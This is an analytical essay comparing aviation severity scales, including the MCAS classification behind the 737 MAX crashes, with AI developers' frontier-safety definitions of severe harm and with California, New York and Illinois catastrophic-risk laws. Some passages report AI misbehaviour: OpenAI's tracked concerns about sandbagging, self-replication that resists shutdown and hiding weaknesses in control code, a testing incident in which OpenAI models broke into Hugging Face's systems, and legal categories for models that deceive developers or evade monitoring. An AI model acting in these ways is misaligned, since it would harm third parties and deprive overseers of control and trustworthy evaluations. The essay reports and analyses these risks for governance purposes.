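The FAA used the Concorde method with different inputs to set the figure for the lightest class. Single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, and systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours. A simple aeroplane has fewer ways to fail, so the FAA assumed ten catastrophic conditions instead of a hundred. Dividing the rate among those ten conditions gives one per million hours for each.

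There is a practical case for the looser limit. A modern display that helps a private pilot find the horizon in cloud may save more lives than a stricter failure rate would, especially if the stricter rate made the display too expensive to buy. The owner of a light aircraft can also choose how it is equipped, which an airline passenger cannot do.

Small aircraft do not always get the looser limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to eVTOL (electric vertical take-off and landing) aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft have only a few seats, so the stricter limit must be due to something other than the number of people aboard, presumably the paying passengers and the people on the ground.

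### From a matrix cell to a decision in operations

An airline's safety manager assesses hazards with likelihood words and a matrix, because failure rates to nine decimal places are rarely available and many hazards are not failures. In the example matrix in ICAO's manual, a major outcome is tolerable even if it is occasional, but a catastrophic one is tolerable only if it is improbable or rarer.

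As in certification, worse outcomes have to be rarer. The main difference is that there is a tolerable zone, whereas the FAA's diagram of severity against probability has only an acceptable and an unacceptable side.

"As low as reasonably practicable" means an organisation keeps reducing a risk until the cost or difficulty of the next reduction is out of proportion to the benefit. ICAO applies this idea to risks that remain in the tolerable zone after the first safeguards, and a cost-benefit analysis helps the organisation decide whether to add more safeguards.

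At the airport with the gulls, draining the grass and sending out a patrol reduced the risk to 3B, which is tolerable. If a second patrol at dawn would cost little and scare off many more birds, the manager should add it. A radar that costs millions and detects few birds the patrol would miss may not be worth buying. If the risk were still 4B, which is intolerable, the manager could not use cost as a reason to stop reducing it.

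The manual also has managers check, among other things, whether a safeguard will last, whether staff will accept it and whether it creates a new hazard. ICAO's example of a new hazard is the reinforced cockpit door, which airlines fitted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps.

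ICAO also lets a company decide that no risk may stay in the tolerable zone once its safeguards are in place. An airline that applied this rule with the example matrix would have to stop flying, because the matrix rates a fatal crash as tolerable at best, even at the lowest likelihood, and every airline runs some risk of one. To keep flying under this rule, it would need either a lower likelihood level, defined with numbers, or an exception for the top severity category.

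### MCAS and the "major" classification

A manufacturer can put a failure condition in a less severe class if the pilots should be able to notice and correct the problem. The FAA calls this an alleviating factor, but not a replacement for sound design. Boeing relied on this factor when it classified a fault in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

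The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aeroplane handled with its nose very high. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS could respond to a steep angle by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aeroplane had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any flight. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when the angle wasn't steep.

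Boeing classified this unintended activation as "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in ordinary flying. It assumed that the pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column and use the trim switches to return the stabiliser to its place. If it kept moving, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off its motors. On these assumptions, the fault would increase the crew's workload and reduce the safety margin, but would not cause a crash.

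On the FAA's scale, a major condition may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, or thirty times a year in the invented fleet. A single sensor that gave a false reading once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure) would just meet that limit, but it would be a hundred times too unreliable for a hazardous condition. If Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have excluded the one-sensor design, however reliable the sensor was.

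The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), in force when the agency certified the MAX in 2017, set a broader objective that single failures should not prevent safe flight and landing "or significantly reduce the capability of the airplane". A significant reduction in capability makes a condition major, so a strict reader who accepted Boeing's classification could still have objected to the single sensor, but the FAA approved it.

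On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up, more than twenty times in all. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct the trim enough, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

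On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began to give false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the stabiliser motors, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They switched the motors on again, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people aboard died.

The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser motors and landed safely in Jakarta. That flight gives Boeing's assumption some support, since it showed that a crew could survive the failure. But the outcome depended on what the pilots worked out in a few noisy minutes, and two of the three crews could not save the aircraft.

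The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined the classification in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the shaking column or the speed and altitude alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

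Indonesia's transport safety committee reached a similar conclusion in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Those assumptions and an incomplete review of the alerts made relying on a single sensor seem appropriate, and the design met the certification requirements. The committee added that a classification more severe than major should have led Boeing to avoid relying on one sensor.

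The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, examined how the approval process had missed the problem. It found in 2019 that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The information was spread over many documents, which made it hard to judge whether the design complied. A severity category rates a failure condition, which is the effect on the whole aeroplane, and someone who assesses the stabiliser separately from the alerts can easily misjudge that effect.

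Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once for each high-angle event and never push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. If an MCAS malfunction had been classified as catastrophic, Boeing would have had to remove the dependence on one sensor before the first passenger flight.

The American guidance has changed too, partly because Congress told the FAA in 2020 to demand clearer documentation of failures and pilots' response times. When a manufacturer relies on the crew to respond to a failure, the FAA now wants the manufacturer to check that a warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it and that they can be expected to act in time. The manufacturer also has to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all.

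The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. If the warnings seem recognisable and the extra work is not excessive, the manufacturer may treat the pilot's correct response as certain. If it is wrong about how pilots will respond, it can still put a fault in too low a severity class, and every later probability calculation will use the wrong limit.

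## How AI developers define severe harm

AI developers define severe harm in their own frameworks, and can change the definitions by publishing a new version. Some definitions give a number of deaths or dollars, and others describe the harm only in words. In aviation, ICAO and the national regulators write the severity definitions, and airlines and manufacturers apply them.

A developer uses its definition in a different way from an airline:

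- It decides which risks are bad enough for its framework to cover.
- For each of those risks it writes a threat model, an account of how someone (or the AI model itself) could cause the harm and which ability would make that possible.
- It sets capability thresholds at those abilities. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

Suppose a developer is worried about an engineered influenza virus. An epidemic could kill thousands of people, so the risk is in scope. The threat model might be that a biology graduate has a laboratory and a motive but cannot get the virus to grow. The developer then tests whether its AI model can help with that step. The threshold would be the same whether the epidemic killed five thousand people or five million, so the developer does not have to estimate the death toll more precisely.

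AI developers use the number of deaths mainly at the start of an assessment, when they decide which risks to consider. In aviation, the severity grade matters until the end of the assessment because it determines how rare the outcome has to be.

### OpenAI's "catastrophic risk" of 2023

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. A footnote defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause "the severe harm or death of many individuals" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The term covers existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and lesser disasters.

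The definition gives a rough figure for money and none for people. "Many individuals" could mean forty or forty thousand.

The framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (a model's ability to act and keep itself running without people) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In each area OpenAI set four risk levels, from low to critical. They look like a severity scale until one reads the descriptions. These are the levels for weapons, in shortened form:

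| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or search engine |
| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help to create a known threat |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or help anyone with basic training in the field to create a threat |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone at all to create a known one, or carry out the whole process with suitable equipment and no human help |

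OpenAI mentions potential deaths only in its reasons for the critical level. It says that a new biological agent could kill millions of people if it were as dangerous as smallpox and the other agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts in its top class.

OpenAI planned to score each model's risk before and after safeguards, much as airlines rate initial and residual risk. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. It reasonably called its estimates of the levels "speculative", since hardly anyone had yet tested models for such abilities.

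### OpenAI's "severe harm" of 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released on 15 April 2025, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version used the same dollar figure but referred to "many individuals" rather than "thousands". The definition no longer mentions existential risk, though human extinction would qualify.

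OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its wider safety work deals with many lesser harms. This is a sensible reason to have a separate category for the worst outcomes, since a team that had to treat every misuse of a chatbot as a possible catastrophe would have little time for risks such as pandemics. It is a weaker reason to have no lower grades, because ICAO's matrix also gives the worst outcomes the strictest treatment and still has four grades for the others.

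The definition leaves some practical questions open. OpenAI does not explain "grave injury", whereas Annex 13 has six tests for a serious one. A grave injury counts as much as a death. It is also unclear whether all the victims must come from one event. If criminals used a model in a thousand separate poisonings that killed three people each, the total would be three thousand, but no single poisoning would come close to the limit. (For legal purposes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does specify a single incident, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.)

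Like ICAO's sample scale, OpenAI's definition implies a rough exchange rate between lives and money. If "thousands" means 5,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $500 billion, one death or grave injury is equivalent to $100 million of damage. Other readings of the same words could give $25 million or $400 million. OpenAI probably did not intend to set an exchange rate, but anyone who uses the definition to compare a cyberattack with an epidemic is applying one.

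### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests, one of which is severity. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these tests. The examples in the last column of the table below are invented.

| Criterion | What has to be true | A risk that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify how frontier AI would lead to the severe harm | A model destroys a city by means that nobody can describe |
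| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | A model helps with a secret weapons process that outsiders cannot study |
| Severe | The threat model would lead to severe harm as OpenAI defines it | A model helps someone derail a train, killing 200 people |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker | A government with an old chemical weapons programme makes more nerve gas |
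| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it | A model gives millions of people slightly bad dietary advice, which doctors correct over several years |

The train fails on severity alone, unless the same ability could also cause something much larger.

OpenAI does not track every risk that meets its severity threshold. A nuclear weapon could kill far more than a few thousand people, but OpenAI does not track nuclear abilities the way it tracks biological ones. Its main reasons are that nobody can fully study the subject without access to classified information and that a builder would face large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological abilities among its "Research Categories", areas where it is still working on threat models or tests and does not measure abilities for every covered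 release.

The other research categories concern the model's own behaviour:

- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, which means doing worse on a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by hiding weaknesses in the code that is supposed to control it

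A model with these abilities could make every other test less reliable, so OpenAI already attaches some consequences to them. If a test shows signs of sandbagging, for instance, OpenAI has to find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi, who blogs about AI, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, measurable things that might go wrong. The research categories partly address this objection, but a danger nobody has thought of would be in neither list. The 2023 version included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", and under the new one, OpenAI still reviews its categories when it learns something significant.

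The FAA grades software by its worst potential effect, even though nobody can assign a failure rate to programming mistakes. If OpenAI followed that approach, it would give the most attention to the most severe risks, even when it had no good test for them.

The "net new" criterion has no real counterpart in aviation. An airport has to manage the hazard from gulls beside a runway even if they lived there before it was built. An AI developer has more reason to ask what risk its product adds, because it cannot remove dangerous information that is already available elsewhere. OpenAI usually compares a model with what people could do with the tools of 2021. The fixed date prevents OpenAI from comparing each model only with the previous one, which could make every increase in risk look small and harmless.

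### High and Critical

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels in 2025 because they had played no operational part in its work. Two thresholds remain. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. There are now three tracked areas:

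| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
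| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had been given a very good mid-career research engineer in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

None of these entries gives a number of victims. OpenAI's argument for this resembles the FAA's treatment of a full and a half-empty airliner. A developer can test whether a model helps someone grow a virus, but has much less idea how many people the virus would infect, because that depends on the strain, the place and how quickly doctors notice.

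However, the levels do not rank outcomes by number of deaths. With help from a model rated High, a novice might release a known contagious virus that kills a million people. With a model rated Critical for cybersecurity, a criminal gang might cause an expensive power cut in which nobody dies. Both cases are hypothetical but consistent with the definitions.

The two thresholds also mix severity with likelihood. OpenAI describes the danger of a High biological model as more likely and more frequent attacks with known agents. In ICAO's matrix, that would move the same outcome up a row, to a higher likelihood. The danger of a Critical model is a new agent that could kill millions, with few defences available. This changes the outcome itself, but ICAO's matrix has no severity column beyond A to record the change.

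Self-improvement fits a severity scale least well, since faster AI research does not injure anyone. OpenAI would treat a model as having reached the Critical level if it were an AI research scientist better than any human, or if there were evidence that a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks instead of about five months) and that this pace lasted several months. OpenAI is concerned that new abilities would then appear faster than people could find and control the risks. An aviation assessor would recognise this as a loss of safety margin, together with a crew too busy to be relied on. Aviation grades those conditions below its top severity level, whereas OpenAI puts them at its highest.

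The thresholds have changed more than the definition of harm. In 2023, a model could reach Critical for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 threshold is lower, requiring this only in many well-protected critical systems. The threshold for biological weapons, however, is now higher. A model that could help anyone create a known biological threat was Critical in 2023, but the 2025 description of Critical omits this case.

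Changes to a definition can alter how a model is classified. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Under the 2023 wording, "many" systems would not have been enough. OpenAI's summary of the finding describes the model's abilities but does not estimate deaths or damage.

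### From a threshold to a decision

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, it tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

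The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more thorough tests, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.

OpenAI requires appropriate security controls while it develops a High model, as well as safeguards before release. Before using a model rated High for cybersecurity on a large scale inside the company, it must also guard against the model acting on its own. The 2025 version of the framework did not yet specify the safeguards that a Critical model needs during development, so it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company specified them.

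A second report lists the ways the severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the risk that remains. For example, the biology graduate might get past the model's refusals, but automatic monitoring might detect the questions and close the account. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process.

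OpenAI defines severe harm fairly precisely but leaves the permitted probability to judgement. Its phrase "sufficiently minimize" serves the same purpose as "extremely improbable" in aircraft certification, but OpenAI attaches no number to it. An engineer whose design has a catastrophic failure rate of five in a billion hours knows that this is five times the limit, whereas a member of the advisory group who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of severe harm in the next year has no limit to compare it with.

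OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when an attacker can use someone else's model instead. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition has no such provision, since a less safe aeroplane from another manufacturer does not reduce the risk to passengers on this one.

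### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and for release. Its reasons were early evidence that Astra might be Critical and an incident during testing in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

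Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe the change as a rewrite and date most of the document to 2023. The general approach and some of the wording do date from then, but the current definition of severe harm, the five criteria and the two-level scheme date from 2025.

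OpenAI's post is mainly about isolating models during training, monitoring what they do and gathering better evidence that they behave as intended. OpenAI did not mention any change to the definition of severe harm. A definition based on thousands of casualties was of limited use for the Hugging Face breach, which caused far less harm but was still serious enough to make OpenAI slow its work. An airline would have had a severity grade for an event like this, as a serious incident or a large loss of safety margin.

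On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is under control. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI refers to a framework in preparation that would codify these practices, and admits that making such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the April 2025 definition most likely still applies.

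### Anthropic's change from numbers to words

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, three months before the beta of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The policy focused on large-scale devastation caused directly by an AI model, and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm uses almost the same figures.

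In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and declines to adopt a number from state law. For novel weapons, it uses COVID-19 as a yardstick. National authorities have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, and estimates that include unreported deaths are much higher.

The comparison gives readers a better sense of scale than "catastrophic" would, and it avoids an argument about whether 990 deaths should count when 1,000 do. "Destabilisation" is harder to apply. If a cyberattack stopped card payments across Europe for a week, one assessor might see a destabilised global system and another a serious disruption to retail. The FAA's "large" and "significant" losses of safety margin are also hard to apply consistently, but an assessor can at least ask an experienced pilot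 to judge them.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind uses the term "severe harm" in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026. The framework's main thresholds are critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The earlier versions, from 2024 and 2025, do not quantify the term in deaths or dollars.

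Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also has tracked capability levels for less extreme risks. This brings it a little closer to aviation's severity scale, which includes lower grades. But a capability level still grades the model, so two accidents with very different consequences could involve models at the same level.

xAI, the developer of Grok, gave a much lower figure in 2025: more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's lower limits, read as at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, are twenty times higher for people and two hundred times higher for money. The implied exchange rate differs too, at about $10 million per death. The crash of a full airliner would be over xAI's limit for deaths and far below OpenAI's, although xAI was concerned with weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure. xAI issued further texts in December 2025 and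 June 2026, so these numbers describe its earlier 2025 position.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon described severe harm in words in the frameworks they published in early 2025. Meta defines a "catastrophic outcome" as large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible. Microsoft looks for model abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and Amazon looks for those that could cause significant harm to the public.

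If its definition of severe harm has no numerical threshold, a company can respond to a danger that might kill only eighty people. It can also decide afterwards that eighty deaths is not "large-scale", and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

### The definitions side by side

| Developer | Date of document | Unit of harm | Number | What the definition triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | People killed or severely harmed; economic damage | "Many" people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Sets the scope; four levels of model ability then limit release and development |
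| OpenAI | April 2025 | People killed or gravely injured; economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tracking, if the risk meets the other four criteria; High and Critical thresholds then require safeguards |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Deaths; damage | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Sets the scope; safety levels then require safeguards |
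| Anthropic | July 2026 | Existential threats; destabilised global systems | No statutory number; COVID-19 as a yardstick for novel weapons | Sets the scope of the policy |
| xAI | 2025, before the December text | Deaths; damage | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion | Sets the scope of the framework |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | "Severe harm" | None in the 2024 and 2025 versions | Critical capability levels; tracked levels cover less extreme risks |
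| Meta | February 2025 | "Catastrophic outcome" | None | Sets the scope; risk thresholds then limit release and development |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Large-scale harm to national security or public safety | None | Selects the abilities to track, which Microsoft grades from low to critical |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Significant harm to the public | None | Critical capability thresholds, which require safeguards |

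## How American state laws define catastrophic risk from AI

California, New York and Illinois now define catastrophic risk from AI by law, and all three use the same casualty threshold. The definition comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. A developer may still keep a separate definition of severe harm for its own purposes.

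Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two results. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
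- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The harm and the conduct have to occur together, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the three kinds of conduct alongside the casualties and damage, as if any one of them were enough. It also gives the casualty threshold as 50 or more, while the act requires at least 51.

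### Likelihood and contribution

"Foreseeable" and "material" are the only words in the definition that limit how unlikely a risk can be. The act defines neither, so it is unclear whether "material" depends on probability alone or also on the size of the harm. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping to cause an epidemic that kills ten million people, and another has a 1 in 100 chance of helping with a gas attack that kills sixty. An assessor who looked only at probability would be more concerned about the second model. One who multiplied probability by deaths would be more concerned about the first, which has 100 expected deaths compared with 0.6 for the second.

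The risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can exist before the model is released. If thieves copied an unreleased model from the developer's servers and used it to make a weapon, the harm would fall under storage.

A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being the main cause. But SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, so a model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating a passage from a library book. This exclusion partly serves the same purpose as OpenAI's "net new" criterion, but differs in that the other source cannot be another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its chatbot by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

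SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably covers lawful military use. A third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little to the main definition.

### Fifty-one people or a billion dollars

Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so thirty deaths and twenty-one serious injuries would meet the threshold. The act does not define a serious injury. Fifty-one people with broken wrists would meet the threshold if a court used the tests in Annex 13, but not if it required lasting disability.

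Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data could count towards the billion-dollar threshold. But a later section of the act, reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53* (2025), excludes any loss in the value of equity. If news of an AI accident reduced the value of a company's shares by $20 billion, none of that loss would count. This seems sensible, since a rumour can make share prices fall that far.

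Lost business is harder to classify as property. If a cyberattack stopped card payments for a week, shops would lose sales, but a lawyer could argue that the lost sales were not property. OpenAI's term, "economic damage", covers such losses more clearly.

Under the single-incident rule, many small harms, such as a thousand separate poisonings, are not counted together. OpenAI's definition leaves this question open. An epidemic from one released virus would presumably be a single incident, but other cases are less clear because the act does not define "incident". If a model working alone broke into forty hospitals over a month and two patients died at each, the result could be counted as eighty deaths in one incident or two deaths in each of forty. Only the first count would meet the act's threshold.

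### Crimes and accidents

SB 53's list of conduct can exclude a disaster however many people die. If someone used a model's advice to derail a train and kill 200 people, the death toll would exceed SB 53's threshold, though not OpenAI's. The derailment would still fall outside SB 53's definition, because it involves none of the listed weapons and a human was in charge. A $2 billion cyberattack would also fall outside the definition if a criminal gang directed the model through every step, but it would count if the gang left the model to do the work alone.

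Ordinary accidents are mostly outside it too. Suppose a water company lets a model run a treatment plant, and the model misreads a sensor and adds a dangerous amount of chlorine, seriously injuring 300 people. A human who made the same honest mistake would not usually be guilty of murder or assault, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. California's legislators mention "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses in the act's findings, but a malfunction of this kind probably does not meet their definition. (Other laws would still apply to the water company.)

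Aviation's definitions have almost the opposite gap, since they cover malfunctions but mostly leave out deliberate harm.

### How the wording changed

California had tried to pass a stronger law the year before. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version, which used the term "hazardous capability". ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* describes the version that passed, which used "critical harm". New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 and later replaced most of its text. These are the main changes:

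| Text | Harm to people | Money | Wording about likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | Developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | 100 or more deaths | $1 billion | "Probable consequence" |
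| SB 53, 2025 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

SB 1047's phrase "mass casualties" was as vague as OpenAI's "many individuals" in 2023. SB 53 replaced the phrase with a number and doubled the dollar threshold. The early version of SB 1047 was broader than SB 53 in that it covered any sufficiently costly cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model enabled. The gang's attack would have counted if it targeted a power grid, for example. However, the early version also required that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, which made it narrower in that respect.

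The 100-death figure for the first RAISE Act comes from a comparison table published by Mondaq. The table lists California's threshold as "50+ deaths" and omits serious injuries, so it may have shortened New York's definition too. The Future of Privacy Forum considers "probable consequence" a narrower standard than California's. A developer might foresee a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic, but few people would call that epidemic a probable consequence of releasing the model.

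Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The Assembly's version of the amendments, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition, including its three kinds of conduct and three exclusions. Hochul signed the Senate's version, which may differ in small details.

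Illinois followed later in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two.

### What the definition triggers

These laws apply to developers based on their size and don't require a finding of catastrophic risk. Anyone who trains a frontier model must report certain incidents and publish basic information about the model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks the framework must cover.

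| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large developers | Large developers, from January 2027 | Large developers, from January 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
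| Hire an independent auditor | Not required | Not required | Every year, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The framework has to cover, among other things, the company's capability thresholds and safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. When it releases a new model, a large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It normally sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

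The threshold for reporting an incident is far below 51 casualties. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model that injures one person, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to an injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category is the closest these laws come to aviation's middle severity grades. An aviation assessor would use such an incident to rate the risk and decide whether to continue, whereas the state laws only require the developer to report it.

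Illinois is the first state to require audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. It has to check the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, including its own framework, but it does not have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### No tolerable probability

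None of these laws sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards but lets the company choose them. The legislators defined the equivalent of a top severity category in ICAO's risk matrix, but did not specify which combinations of severity and likelihood are acceptable or intolerable.

SB 53 does not forbid a company from accepting a 5 per cent chance per year of an incident that kills sixty people, if its published framework describes this approach honestly and the company follows it. Suppose a second company promises to accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year, then knowingly releases a model with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. That risk is 500 times lower than the first company's, but only the second company has broken the law, because it failed to comply with its own framework. The attorney general could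 seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

A developer therefore has a legal reason to promise little. Publicity may encourage it to promise more, since customers and journalists can read the framework and the developer must publish a justification for any material change. California's legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency, and that safety would partly depend on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

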